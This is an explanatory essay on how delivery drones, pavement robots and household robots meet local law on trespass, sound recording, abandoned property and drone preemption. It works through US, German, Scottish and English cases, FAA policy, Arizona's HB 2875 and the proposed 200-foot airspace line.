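# How mobile robots should follow local rules on trespass, recording and property

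## What the rules on entry, recording and property require

Mobile robots are machines that sense their surroundings and move through them with little or no human steering. They include drones that carry parcels or cameras, small wheeled delivery robots that travel on pavements (US statutes usually call them personal delivery devices), and household robots that clean, fetch and tidy. Between them, they enter places that belong to other people, carry cameras and microphones past strangers, and pick up things that someone owns. Long-standing rules cover all of these activities, but they differ between countries, states and cities, and the people who wrote them nearly always assumed that a human would be entering, listening or taking.

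People disagree about how robots should come to follow such rules. Some would have a national or state legislature set one rule for everyone, while others would leave the choice to landowners and cities. Engineers have tried writing the rules as code, teaching robots from human behaviour, and having a language model read the law. All of these approaches need an account of what the rules require, which is more complicated than "stay off private land" or "do not film people".

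Some of the rules are written law, which covers statutes, city by-laws and court judgments. Others are an owner's wishes. A householder who tells couriers to use the side gate, for example, has made a rule for that property alone and can change it at any time. Many of the remaining rules are custom, the unwritten norms that let people ring a stranger's doorbell but not try the handle. (A norm is a shared standard of what a setting requires, allows or forbids, whether or not it is also law.) These sources can conflict. In the German city of Karlsruhe, the waste by-law, Stadt Karlsruhe's *Abfallentsorgungssatzung* (1996), obliges owners to tolerate entry for collecting waste and for checking that households sort it, even if they want to keep everyone out. Custom can also allow more than statute does. NatureScot's *Scottish Outdoor Access Code* (2018), the official guidance on using the Scottish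 countryside, notes that the public have long enjoyed some places and activities that the access statute does not cover, and that this customary access continues.

### Entry and the implied licence

Trespass means entering or remaining on another's land, or sending an object there, without permission or legal authority. Karlsruhe's refuse collectors have legal authority. Most other visitors depend on permission, which lawyers call a licence, and usually nobody has stated it. An implied licence is permission that custom presumes without anyone stating it, such as permission to walk up to a front door and knock. (How far a landowner's rights reach into the air, and so whether a drone passing overhead trespasses at all, is a separate quarrel.)

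The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Florida v. Jardines* (2013) contains an unusually full account of what that permission covers. In 2006 two Miami-Dade detectives walked up to Joelis Jardines' front door with a dog trained to smell narcotics. The dog sat down at the base of the door to signal a find, and the police used this to get a search warrant. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the visit was itself a search under the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches by the government, because no householder implicitly allows what the detectives did on the porch. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, set out the terms of the permission, or licence. A visitor may approach by the front path, knock promptly and wait briefly, but must then leave unless invited to stay. Scalia observed that Girl Scouts and trick-or-treaters follow these terms without legal training. He also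 held that a licence is limited to a purpose as well as an area, so someone who explores the front path with a metal detector has exceeded it, even if he is standing where the postman stands.

Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in *Jardines*, agreed that the licence exists and comes from custom, but he described its limits in more detail. The visitor must keep to the usual path and stay out of the garden, may not generally come in the middle of the night, and may not linger. Within those limits, the visitor need not knock or speak to anyone, just as people delivering mail, packages and flyers leave the item and go. Alito thought the detectives had complied because they took the paved path, kept the dog on a leash and stayed only a minute or two. He added that the majority had found no case in any common-law country that made bringing a dog a trespass.

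The justices' disagreement about the dog also applies to a robot with sensors. On Alito's view, a delivery robot could stay within the licence by keeping to the right route, hour and length of stay, all of which a machine can measure. On the majority's view, what the visitor is there to find out also matters. Justice Elena Kagan, in a concurring opinion that two other justices joined, compared the dog to a stranger who stands on the porch and looks through the windows with very powerful binoculars. By that reasoning, a robot that uses its camera to find the doorstep is in a better legal position than one that uses the same camera to survey the living room, although an onlooker could not tell them apart.

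*Jardines* limits what the police may do and is not a ruling on private couriers. It is good evidence of the custom, but every ordinary visitor the justices mention is a person. This hardly matters when the householder has ordered the delivery, since the order comes close to express permission, but it does matter for a robot that cuts across a neighbour's path or leaves a flyer at every house in the street. Such a robot would need a custom of admitting machines, which would take time to form.

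An implied licence is a presumption about what the owner would allow, so the owner can displace it. A spoken refusal ends it, and a visitor who stays after a fair chance to leave becomes a trespasser. Signs are harder to interpret. "No soliciting" applies to salespeople but not postal workers, because it names a purpose. "No trespassing" is nearly circular, because it prohibits entry without permission but leaves open whether custom still permits someone to walk to the door. The majority in *Jardines* did not settle that question.

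Owners have less say when a statute grants the right to enter. A walker exercising a statutory right of access does not lose it because the owner doesn't want walkers on the land. The statute sets the limits, and an owner who wants further limits has to obtain a restriction or a court order.

### Owning, holding and abandoning things

The law on handling objects depends on relationships that nobody can see. Owning a thing means having the right to use it, dispose of it and exclude others from it, while possessing it means having it under one's control. A thief possesses a stolen bicycle without owning it. A courier holding a parcel for someone else is a bailee, who owes that person its safe return or delivery. An owner abandons a thing by giving up possession and intending to give up ownership as well. The thing then belongs to nobody, and the first person to take it may keep it. A household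 robot tidying a living room may find a guest's coat, a library book and yesterday's newspaper on the same sofa. Only the newspaper might be rubbish, and someone may still want it to finish the crossword.

German courts have held that someone who throws a thing away may still own it. Late on 4 June 2018, two women used a square key to open a supermarket's locked waste container and took out food. A local court found them guilty of theft. It gave them a warning, held a fine of 15 daily payments of 15 euros in reserve, and ordered eight hours' work at a food bank. The women argued that if throwing something into a rubbish container does not give up ownership, nothing does. The Bavarian Supreme Court disagreed. It held that nobody else gains a right to take a thing because it is worthless, and that an owner who means to give it only to a particular recipient, here a disposal firm, has not abandoned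 it.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) let the convictions stand in *2 BvR 1985/19, 2 BvR 1986/19* (2020). It held that the criminal courts must decide case by case whether waste has become ownerless, is on offer to anyone who wants it, or still belongs to the owner. The criminal courts had relied on four facts: the container stood on the supermarket's own ground, it was locked, a paid contractor was due to empty it, and the lock was a response to earlier takings. A robot with a good camera could establish the first two facts, but it could not see the contract or the reason for the lock from the loading bay.

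### Seeing, recording, storing and disclosing

A person on the pavement can look at a house, record it on film, store the film and disclose it by posting it. Different rules apply to each step, and looking is usually the least restricted. Even the majority in *Jardines* accepted that police officers need not shield their eyes as they pass a home on a public road. The distinction between looking and recording is less clear for robots, because a navigation camera turns everything in its view into data, if only for a fraction of a second. Data protection law, which is a separate subject, governs much of what may happen to that data afterwards.

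Many places have stricter rules for recording sound than for recording images, and the rules for sound differ mainly in whose consent they require. An all-party rule allows the recording of a private conversation only if everyone in it agrees. A one-party rule, which US federal law and New York's law follow, requires only one participant's consent, and that participant may be the one making the recording. California has an all-party rule. Section 632 of the California Penal Code (2024) makes it a crime to intentionally use an electronic amplifying or recording device to eavesdrop on or record a confidential communication without the consent of all parties. Because the section covers amplifying devices, a robot with a sensitive microphone can bring its user within the section even if the robot saves nothing. The rule is stricter for calls on cellular or cordless phones, where all parties must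 consent whether or not the call is confidential, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2021), a US group that gives journalists legal help.

### Four acts in named places

The table sets four ordinary acts side by side, first for a person and then for a robot travelling alone.

| Act | Place | A person | A robot on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking up to a front door | United States | Lawful by custom, within limits of path, hour, time and purpose | Unsettled, unless the householder has invited it |
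| Crossing open land | Scotland | Lawful on most land, by statute | No statutory right |
| Crossing open land | England | Lawful on mapped access land, for open-air recreation | No statutory right |
| Recording a conversation in the street | California | Unlawful without everyone's consent, if the conversation is confidential | The same, with the operator answerable |
| Taking recyclables from the kerb | New York City | Outside the city's removal ban on foot; within it by motor vehicle, above three items a day | Probably within the ban |
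| Taking rubbish from the kerb | Karlsruhe | Unlawful without authority | The same, with the operator answerable |

The last column is lopsided because prohibitions are easier to apply to robots than rights are. Statutes grant rights to "everyone" or "any person", and a robot is not a person. Its operator, meaning the company or person that deploys it and answers for it in law, would have to show that a person's right to go somewhere includes a right to send a machine there instead. Prohibitions already cover the operator, because someone who uses a machine to record or take something has still recorded or taken it.

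**Open land.** Scotland has one of the broadest access rights anywhere. Under section 1 of the *Land Reform (Scotland) Act 2003*, everyone may be on land for recreation, for certain educational activities, or for a business activity that could also be done without profit, such as leading a guided walk. Everyone may also cross land to get from one place to another, and the list of purposes does not apply to crossing. On the wording, a courier may therefore carry a parcel across a moor on foot. Section 9 rules out using a delivery robot, because it removes the right from anyone who is on or crossing land "in or with a motorised vehicle or vessel", with an exception for vehicles built or adapted for a disabled person who is using them. The word "with" seems broad enough to cover a hiker followed by a luggage robot.

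The official guidance is more restrictive for drones than the legislation. Section 1 allows access above the surface of the land as well as on it, and it is arguable whether a drone is a "vehicle". But NatureScot's code excludes any form of motorised recreation or passage, and the Scottish Government's *Public access to land* describes the whole right as one of responsible non-motorised access, with exceptions for places such as gardens and fields of crops.

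Scottish landowners have few remedies against those who fall outside the right to roam. According to *A Practical Guide to the Right to Roam in Scotland* (Sanders, 2023), an owner can sue a trespasser for losses only in limited circumstances, and in practice an aggrieved owner simply asks the person to leave. This works only if the trespasser can understand the request. If a robot cannot understand it and displays no telephone number, the owner has very little recourse.

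England's right is narrower than Scotland's in both place and purpose. The *Countryside and Rights of Way Act 2000*, which also covers Wales, entitles any person to enter and remain on "access land" for open-air recreation, provided they break no wall, fence or gate and observe the listed restrictions. Access land is chiefly mapped mountain, moor, heath and down, together with registered commons and land above 600 metres. According to the Act's explanatory notes, improved grassland does not count as open country. Elsewhere a walker needs a public right of way or the owner's permission. Schedule 2 to the Act withdraws the right from anyone who drives or rides a vehicle on the land or takes part in an activity with a commercial purpose. The commercial restriction rules out delivery companies. The vehicle restriction is looser than Scotland's, since a walker followed by a robot is arguably neither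 driving nor riding it. Anyone who becomes a trespasser by breaking these conditions may not return to that land, or enter other land with the same owner, for 72 hours, so complying can require knowing who owns the neighbouring land.

If a delivery robot with its microphone on passes two people talking on a pavement in California, whether its operator has committed an offence depends on whether the conversation was confidential. Under section 632, a conversation is not confidential if the speakers could reasonably have expected someone to overhear or record them. The rule therefore does not cover loud talk at a bus stop, but it may cover a quiet exchange on an empty street. The operator could also argue that it intended only to listen for traffic, not to record a conversation. A one-party consent rule would do little to help the operator here, because the robot is only passing by and neither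 speaker has agreed to be recorded. It could help when a customer speaks to the robot, because the operator can then claim to be a participant.

**Rubbish at the kerb.** In *California v. Greenwood* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by six votes to two that the police may search bags left out for collection without a warrant, because a householder cannot reasonably expect privacy in bags that animals, children, scavengers and snoops can get at. The ruling did not decide who owned the bags, though people sometimes take it to mean that rubbish on an American kerb is free for anyone. The justices also disagreed about custom. Justice William Brennan wrote in dissent that going through another person's rubbish offends "commonly accepted notions of civilized behavior".

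Whether someone may take rubbish away depends largely on local law. The New York City Administrative Code makes it unlawful for anyone but the sanitation department and its agents to remove recyclable material from the kerb outside a home and transport it by motor vehicle. The civil penalty is $500 for a first offence and rises to $1,000, and the vehicle's owner is also liable. People who take three or fewer items a day are exempt, but not if they take refrigerators or other appliances that contain refrigerant. The provision does not apply to someone who carries off a sack of cans on foot, although a separate one forbids interfering with the department's collections. The New York City Council's *Int. No. 889-A*, the bill that became the present law in 2013, cites a rise in thefts of recyclables by people using motor vehicles.

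The definitions cover more than the rule's purpose requires. A "motor vehicle" is any vehicle operated on a street by anything other than human or animal power, and "street" includes the pavement. A battery-powered robot on wheels seems to fit this definition, so it would break the law by carrying away a load that a person could lawfully carry away by hand. It is unclear whether a robot on legs is a "vehicle", because the code does not define that word.

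Karlsruhe's by-law does not distinguish between people on foot and wheeled robots. Unauthorised people may neither search nor remove waste that a household has set out for collection, and the city can fine those who do. The city owns the waste only once the crew loads it onto the truck. Until then, a broken chair on the pavement may still belong to the householder, or to nobody. Taking it breaches the by-law in either case, so a robot should not take the chair even if it has correctly concluded that the chair was abandoned.

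### Where a rule can enter a robot

A robot repeats a loop of sensing, planning and moving, often many times a second. Software uses readings from cameras, microphones, laser scanners and satellite positioning to estimate where the robot is and what surrounds it, such as a path, a gate, a person or a box. A planner then compares possible routes or movements, rejects those that break a fixed constraint, and picks the one that takes the least time or energy or carries the least risk. A controller turns that choice into commands for motors or rotors, the robot moves, and the sensors take new readings. Designers can apply a rule at any of these steps. They can switch off a microphone before it captures anything, mark a lawn as closed with a geofence (a boundary stored as coordinates), have the planner reject or penalise a route, or have the controller stop the robot at a gate. The operator can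 also refuse the job before the robot sets out. The right step depends on the rule. A limit on recording has to take effect at the sensor, because the microphone may already have picked up a conversation by the time the planner compares routes. The planner can apply a rule about abandoned property, but that rule depends on what the owner meant to do with the item, which sensors can't measure.

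## The case for one rule across a country or state

Companies that deliver by drone or pavement robot want few rulemakers. One drone flight can cross several suburbs, and a company that operates in many states has to fit its software and training to the law in each. If every city sets its own heights, hours and closed areas, the company must find those rules, track changes to them and work out which one applies when two conflict. A single national or state rule would let it do this once. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flight, agrees with much of this argument, and some state legislatures have acted on it by taking powers away from cities.

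*Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2026) makes the industry's case in response to an FAA proposal on drone flights near sensitive sites. The association, CCIA, is a trade group for technology companies, some of which want to deliver parcels by drone. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that, under the proposal, a site would get protection only if its operators applied to the FAA and showed that safety or security required a restriction. Congress had told the FAA to set up this process by early 2017, but the agency did not publish its proposal until May 2026. By then, 25 states had written their own drone laws for critical infrastructure, according to the trade news site DroneXL (2026).

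CCIA's examples show how those state laws restrict a drone company. The FAA proposal would allow certain flights below 400 feet over detention facilities, but CCIA says Texas bans them outright. Nevada makes it a crime to fly within 500 feet horizontally or 250 feet vertically of a "critical facility" without the owner's consent, and its definition covers mines, pipelines and transmission lines that the FAA's list leaves out. CCIA calls these requirements contradictory, which overstates the problem a little, because an operator can obey both governments by staying away. Staying away means a longer route, though, and in Nevada an operator may also have to find out who owns each power line and ask for consent.

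The evidence on cost is weaker. CCIA claims that state-by-state regulation can cost firms in heavily regulated industries over 3% of their annual operating budgets, citing a 2023 working paper by Francesco Trebbi and colleagues. But Trebbi's team estimated what US firms pay staff to comply with all regulation, which came to between 1.3% and 3.3% of the average firm's wage bill. They did not measure how much of that spending comes from differences between states, and their data end in 2014, before drone delivery was a business.

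### What federal law displaces

Preemption occurs when a higher government's law displaces a lower government's rule. In the United States, federal preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution. Congress can expressly preempt state law in a statute. It can also occupy a whole field of regulation, in which case even a local copy of the federal rule is invalid. Under conflict preemption, a local rule fails if nobody could obey both it and the federal rule, or if it frustrates the federal rule's purpose.

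The FAA's *State and Local Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Fact Sheet* (2023) applies these principles to drones. The agency claims sole authority over aviation safety and the efficient use of airspace at every altitude. GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020), a legal study by the auditors who work for Congress, explains why federal officials extend this claim to the ground. Federal law defines "navigable airspace" as the air above the minimum safe altitudes that the FAA sets. The FAA has set none for drones, and transportation officials told GAO that they therefore treat the minimum as zero feet, or "the blades of grass".

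States still have some say in what happens below the treetops. The FAA says that it controls certain subjects, not certain layers of air, so whether a local rule survives depends on its purpose and its effect on flight. A city that sets a height limit to prevent crashes is regulating aviation safety, which is reserved to the federal government. If a city bans drones from its whole territory to protect privacy, federal law very likely preempts the ban, because drones could no longer cross the city. A privacy limit that covers only low flights over a park or school has a better chance, as does a security limit over a water treatment plant if delivery drones can still pass higher up.

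The agency also says states may generally legislate on subjects such as privacy, voyeurism, harassment, trespass, land use and zoning, and photography of particular facilities, as long as they do not impair the reasonable use of the airspace. States and cities may decide where drones take off and land. They may also restrict flights in the "immediate reaches" of a property, a phrase from the Supreme Court's 1946 *Causby* decision, to the extent that the flights substantially interfere with the owner's actual use and enjoyment of it.

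The interference test is awkward for a machine to apply because it requires a judgment about how a flight affects the people below. A fixed height limit would be simpler, since a drone can measure its height. The FAA describes one such proposal, which would have made anyone who flew below 350 feet over land without the owner's express permission liable for trespass, but cites it as an example of a law that raises preemption problems. The FAA also says that states may not designate drone routes or require geofencing as safety equipment. Federal policy therefore rules out some of the local rules that software could follow most easily, but leaves the interference test in place.

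The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 gives some commercial operators further protection. It expressly preempts state laws that relate to the prices, routes or services of air carriers with federal authority to provide interstate transport. The FAA says this can cover drone companies with that authority. A state law may therefore bind a hobbyist with a camera drone but not a delivery company flying over the same street.

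### Singer v. City of Newton

The fact sheet is the FAA's view of its own powers, and courts do not have to accept all of it. The main early test was *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017), in the federal district court in Massachusetts. Newton, a city near Boston, had passed a drone ordinance in December 2016, chiefly to protect its residents' privacy. Michael Singer, a resident with an FAA drone pilot's certificate, challenged four of its provisions. Two required all owners to register their drones with the city and banned flight beyond the operator's line of sight. The other two required the landowner's permission to fly below 400 feet over private land and the city's permission to fly at any height over city property.

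Judge William Young struck down all four rules, but he did not accept Singer's broadest argument, that the federal government had taken over the entire field. The FAA had written that states and cities might be best placed to deal with some aspects of drone use, such as privacy. Young therefore looked mainly for conflicts with federal law. The two permission rules failed because the FAA required small drones to stay below 400 feet, where Newton required permission from whoever owned the ground. Together, these requirements left nowhere in the city to fly without permission, although Congress had told the FAA to bring drones into the national airspace. The line-of-sight rule failed because the FAA allows a designated observer to watch the drone in the pilot's place and can waive the requirement. The registration rule failed because the FAA had called federal registration exclusive.

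Singer had not challenged much of the ordinance, so those parts survived, including the clauses against using a drone for surveillance or to invade a place where someone reasonably expects privacy. Young added that Newton was free to redraft the rest. A city registration requirement might fare better today, since the FAA now says that one that is purely ministerial, and does not regulate safety or the use of airspace, is likely to stand.

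The ruling may persuade courts elsewhere but does not bind them, because it came from a trial court and the appeal ended without a decision on the merits. GAO found in 2020 that no other federal court had ruled on the merits of who may regulate low drone flights, though one had questioned whether Congress and the FAA can regulate all of them, particularly over private land. In *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw* (2023), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi held that federal law did not preempt a narrower kind of state law, Texas's limits on low flights over prisons, stadiums and critical infrastructure. This uncertainty helps explain why CCIA wants the FAA to write preemption into the text of its new rule. Otherwise, a company would have to challenge state laws one at a time, and it might lose.

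### Part 108 and the people under the route

The FAA's largest attempt at a uniform rule is its proposed Part 108, which would allow routine flight beyond the operator's visual line of sight. Drone delivery depends on such flights, but companies now need individual waivers or exemptions for them. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the drone industry's association, AUVSI, describes this system as a patchwork that has kept the business small.

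The FAA published the proposal in August 2025. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2025), drones would fly at or below 400 feet and launch from designated sites with controlled access. A company would ask the FAA to approve its flight area and submit the area's boundaries, the expected daily flights, and the zones for takeoff, landing and loading. Lower-risk operators would need a permit, which would limit parcel delivery fleets to around 100 drones. Larger fleets, and flights over the most densely populated areas, would need a certificate and closer supervision. The company would be responsible for compliance, whereas the existing rules make the individual pilot responsible.

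All of these requirements concern safety, and the proposal treats property as a safety matter too. Operators would have to report any flight that caused more than $500 of damage, but a flight that annoyed a householder without breaking anything would not meet that test. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, objects in its *APA Comments* (2025) that the proposal does not provide for local input on flights over people's streets and homes. Only the company and the FAA would therefore be involved in approving a flight area.

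Privacy gets little more attention. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2025) published a privacy assessment of the proposal, but it did so because the rule would collect information from the people and businesses that respond to it. EPIC, which is worried about everyone else, asked the FAA to require each operator to publish an assessment of its drones' sensors, including camera resolution and zoom, and of what happens to the data. It also wanted operators to collect only the data a flight needs. For instance, a drone inspecting a railway could block out neighbouring gardens in its video. If the final rule adds none of this, state law, which varies, will continue to set most of the limits on what a passing drone may record.

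The final text may differ from the proposal. The FAA sent it to the White House for review on 10 July 2026, but its substance was not public at the time (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). It was still under review on 3 December, four days before the deadline set by Congress (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

### States that overrule their cities

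A state can stop its cities from regulating drones without the FAA's help, because cities generally get their powers from the state. Arizona barred local drone rules in 2016. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2875* (2026), which the governor approved on 4 June 2026, restates that ban and expressly extends it to commercial drone delivery. Cities, towns and counties may not adopt any ordinance, policy or rule that relates to owning or operating a drone or a delivery system, and any such rule is void, whenever it was adopted. The state Senate passed the bill 29 to 0, and the House gave its final approval 43 to 12, according to the summary in the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2875* (2026).

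Most of the exceptions concern activity on the ground. A city may still require land-use approval for delivery drones to take off, dock or land in a residential zone or within 150 feet of the zone's outer boundary. In other zones, it may not withhold a permit for a drone to operate, take off, dock or land. A city may also control the use of its own property, run its own drones, and limit where hobbyists launch model aircraft in its parks. Within two and a half miles of the recorded coordinates of the larger airports, cities keep their ordinary zoning, building and fire powers over drone facilities, as long as they do not govern flight paths or effectively prohibit delivery.

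The residential exception protects people from living next door to a drone depot, but it probably gives a city much less control over deliveries. Some delivery drones hover and lower the parcel on a line, so they arguably never land, dock or take off in the residential zone. The Act does not define "landing", so a city that wanted to regulate hovering deliveries would have to argue for a broad meaning of the word, despite a general ban on rules about drone operation.

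Arizona also lets cities enforce existing regulations that are not explicitly for drones. A noise ordinance that covers every machine seems to qualify. It is less clear whether a general noise ordinance that a city passes next year, perhaps with drones in mind, would qualify, because "existing" could mean in force when the Act took effect or in force when the city enforces it.

Colorado's legislature considered and rejected a similar step. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-024* (2026) would have created an "Unmanned Aircraft Systems Rights and Authorities Act". Its opponents included the state's association of cities and towns, which argued in Colorado Municipal League's *SB26-024* (2026) that the bill went further than consistency with federal law required. In the League's view, it would have voided existing ordinances and restricted how cities manage public property and protect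 wildlife, neither of which has much to do with aviation. Colorado General Assembly's *State & Local Unmanned Aircraft Regulation* (2026) records that a Senate committee adopted several amendments, then voted 5–2 against advancing the bill. The committee postponed it indefinitely on 25 February 2026, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-024 Fiscal Note* (2026). A company flying in both Phoenix and Denver therefore faces different local powers in each city.

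### Pavement robots

No federal agency has a comparable hold over American pavements, so states have written rules for personal delivery devices that are uniform within their borders but differ from state to state. Virginia passed the first such statute in 2017. As passed, it covered robots weighing up to 50 pounds without cargo and travelling at up to 10 miles an hour, and it let cities set stricter limits or ban the robots. Pennsylvania's Act 106 of 2020 allows robots weighing up to 550 pounds without cargo to travel at up to 12 miles an hour in pedestrian areas and 25 on roads. It gives them the legal standing of pedestrians but requires them to yield to human pedestrians.

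These differences affect a pavement robot's daily work less than they would a drone's, because the robot usually stays within a few miles of its base. But they do matter to manufacturers. A company that built a 300-pound robot for Pittsburgh could not have used it in Richmond under Virginia's original law, and changing the software would not have made it legal.

Japan's national rule allows one robot design to work on pavements across the country. Its revised Road Traffic Act, in force since April 2023, created a category of small remotely operated vehicles that use the pavement much as pedestrians do. They may be at most 120 centimetres long, 70 wide and 120 high, may not exceed 6 kilometres an hour, and must give way to pedestrians. An operator must notify the prefecture's public safety commission in advance but no longer needs a road-use permit for each trial. The speed limit, less than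 a third of Pennsylvania's for pedestrian areas, is low enough for robots to share narrow pavements but makes deliveries slow.

Japan's law and the American statutes are traffic rules that limit a robot's size and speed and set who goes first at a crossing. They don't give it permission to leave the pavement and go up a garden path, so the last few metres of a delivery still depend on the householder's order or an implied licence.

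### What a uniform rule leaves in place

The same is true in the air. The table compares how the FAA's stated policy and Arizona's new law treat several kinds of local rule.

| Local rule | FAA policy | Arizona law |
|---|---|---|
| City-wide ban on drone flights | Very likely preempted | Void |
| Compulsory geofencing for safety | Preempted | Void if a city imposes it |
| Privacy limit on low flights over a school | More likely to stand | Void if a city imposes it |
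| Zoning of delivery depots | Generally a local matter | City keeps approval in and beside residential zones, with limited powers elsewhere |
| Existing general noise rule | Likely to stand unless it impairs reasonable use of the airspace | Cities may enforce it |
| Landowner's claim for substantial interference | Likely to stand | The Act leaves state property law as it was |

The FAA leaves room for carefully limited local rules about drones, but Arizona removes nearly all local rules on drone flight, even sensible ones, and replaces them with few of its own. A drone company there no longer has to check each city's drone ordinance, but the statute does not set how low a drone may fly over a garden or how long it may hover outside a bedroom window. Courts decide those questions under the ordinary law of trespass, nuisance and privacy after someone complains.

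Under a single rule, private owners can also still refuse robots on their land. Arizona's ban applies to cities, towns and counties, so it does not stop a landlord or a homeowners' association from forbidding deliveries on its own land. A customer can ask for parcels at the back gate, and a neighbour can tell the company to keep its drones out of her garden. It is less clear whether she can keep them out of the air above it. Consent rules for recording sound also still differ between states such as California and New York.

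The argument about crossing boundaries also supports state rules better than national ones. EPIC points out that airliners need the same rules everywhere, while a drone ban in one place generally has little effect on the next, since even drones that fly beyond the operator's sight usually travel a limited distance. EPIC is right about distance but overlooks how small many local governments are. A flight of a few miles rarely crosses a state line, but it can easily cross three suburbs, so a state rule removes almost as much confusion for that flight as a federal one. A national rule would also save money for companies that want to sell the same service in fifty states, but that benefit has to be weighed against any reasons those states have for wanting different rules.

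## The case for local control by landowners and cities

The main argument for letting landowners and cities set the terms is that local people have to live with the robots. A drone company deals with a city's rules when it plans a service, but the people under the route may hear drones every few minutes once it is running. People who share a pavement with delivery robots have to step or steer around them every day. Local officials already decide where a bar or a warehouse may open, because they know their streets better than a national agency does. Supporters of local control would treat drone routes and pavement robots the same way.

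Landowners and cities don't always want the same thing. If each owner decides who may enter, one owner can refuse a service that the rest of the street likes. If the city decides, it can admit a drone company that an owner can't stand, or ban one she uses every week.

### Causby and the air above a chicken farm

In 1942, US military aircraft began using an airport near Greensboro, North Carolina, beside a small chicken farm owned by the Causby family. The approach path to one runway crossed the farm at 83 feet, which was 67 feet above the house. About 150 chickens died after flying into walls in fright, and the family lost sleep and gave up the business. The Causbys sued the government for taking their property without paying for it.

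The U.S. Supreme Court agreed in *United States v. Causby* (1946) that the flights had taken a right over the land. It rejected the old doctrine that a landowner owns the air all the way up, because every transcontinental flight would then expose its operator to countless trespass suits. But it held that owners must have exclusive control of the "immediate reaches" of the air above their land, since otherwise they could not put up a building or even a fence. They own at least as much of that space as they can occupy or use, even if they have built nothing in it.

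The Court declined to say where the immediate reaches end, and its reasoning supports two different tests. It put invasions of the low air in the same category as invasions of the surface, which suggests that one low flight is a trespass, just as one walk across a lawn is. It also held that flights are a taking only if they are so low and frequent that they directly and immediately interfere with the use of the land. A drone that crosses a garden once at 100 feet might be a trespass under the first test but would almost certainly not be a taking under the second. *Causby* doesn't settle which test applies to a delivery company, because the case was about what the government must pay for, and a householder's claim against a private company depends mainly on state law.

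The decision also weakens the federal view that navigable airspace for drones starts at ground level. In 1946 the minimum altitude for airliners was 500 feet by day. The Court remarked that if regulators had set it at 83 feet, it would have had to consider whether that regulation was valid, so lowering the minimum does not automatically remove the owner's rights.

### What people think they own

In a January 2023 YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans, nearly 85% thought landowners had the right to exclude drones from the air above their land up to some height, and 69% put that height at 400 feet or more, which is about as high as the FAA generally lets drones fly. Troy Rule, a law professor at Arizona State University who favours strong rights for owners, commissioned the questions and reported the results in *Policy Questions for an Emerging Drone Industry* (Center for Growth and Opportunity, 2023).

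The wording probably affected these figures. Five of the six possible answers gave landowners a right to exclude drones and differed only in height. None offered the interference test, so a person who would accept an occasional drone but not a constant stream had no suitable answer. The response to a more concrete question is harder to attribute to wording. Rule asked whether owners of homes near a depot should be able to stop drones from passing over at 200 feet every five minutes in daylight, seven days a week, and 76% said they should.

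The poll found even more support for cities, with 84% in favour of letting them restrict commercial drones in certain areas. But the question described restrictions that a city had found necessary for its citizens' "well-being, safety, or privacy", which are hard to oppose. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Americans are worried about unregulated drone delivery services* (2024) reports a fairer survey, in which 1,031 adults read the case for consistent national rules and the case for local differences before choosing between them. It found that 77% wanted states and local governments to be free to add stricter rules on drone delivery, with similar support among Republicans (78%) and Democrats (79%). The Accelerator wants more regulation of the industry, and few of its respondents can have lived under a delivery route, but wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large majority.

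### A line at 200 feet

Courts could replace the vague phrase "immediate reaches" with a specific height. In *Drones, Airspace Design, and Aerial Law in States and Cities*, the lawyer Brent Skorup (2022) proposed a legal presumption that private rights end and federally managed airspace begins at 200 feet. He was writing for the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group. Under his proposal, a judge would presume that any drone flying lower over private property without consent was trespassing. The owner would not have to prove noise, damage or lost enjoyment.

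Skorup also argues that governments may have to pay compensation if they open this air to drones. He relies on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that gave union organisers access to farms. The Court wrote that government-authorised invasions of property, "whether by plane, boat, cable, or beachcomber", are physical takings. This helps his case, but a brief mention of planes in a dispute over farm access is weak support for the idea that every low drone flight is a taking, especially as *Causby* required frequent flights and real interference.

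The *Drone Integration and Zoning Act* (2025), which Senator Mike Lee introduced in the U.S. Senate in April 2025, would write the same 200-foot limit into federal law. It defines the immediate reaches as the first 200 feet above the ground and removes them from the navigable airspace for drones. The FAA could not authorise a civil drone to fly there without the property owner's permission. Between 200 and 400 feet, the FAA would have exclusive authority. Owners could still bring any state-law claim over flights above 200 feet.

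The bill would also give cities some control. Below 200 feet, the FAA would have to allow reasonable state, local and tribal limits on the time, manner and place of flights, such as speed limits, restrictions near schools and parks, and noise rules. The bill would also end the protection that the Airline Deregulation Act may give drone companies against state laws on routes and services. In return, cities would have 60 days to decide on a complete application for a take-off and landing site, and they could not ban drones throughout their territory or make it nearly impossible to reach higher airspace. It is uncertain how much this last limit would achieve, because a later clause says that it does not stop local governments from regulating drones below 200 feet, and every delivery drone has to pass through that space.

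In 2018, the Uniform Law Commission, which writes model statutes for states, had a draft that would have given landowners a right to exclude drones up to 200 feet. Joshua Turner and Baxenberg (2018) responded in *Causby and effect* with the industry's main objection, that an operator would need permission from every landowner below. The Commission later dropped the 200-foot line, and Turner and Baxenberg welcomed that decision in *Clearing the Air*. According to Rule, the drone industry's allies then helped draft a version that weighed several factors, much as a court does in a nuisance case, but that version failed too.

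Rule's poll suggests that those permissions would be hard to collect. He asked how much people would charge a retailer to fly over their home 20 times an hour, at 200 feet or higher, while nobody was in. About 14% would allow it for free and another 17% would accept a dollar an hour or less, but 35% would refuse at any price. If a direct route crosses ten homes and each owner independently has a 35% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten agree is 0.65^10, or about 1.3%. Real offers of money might change some minds, and neighbours influence one another, but a single refusal would still block the direct route.

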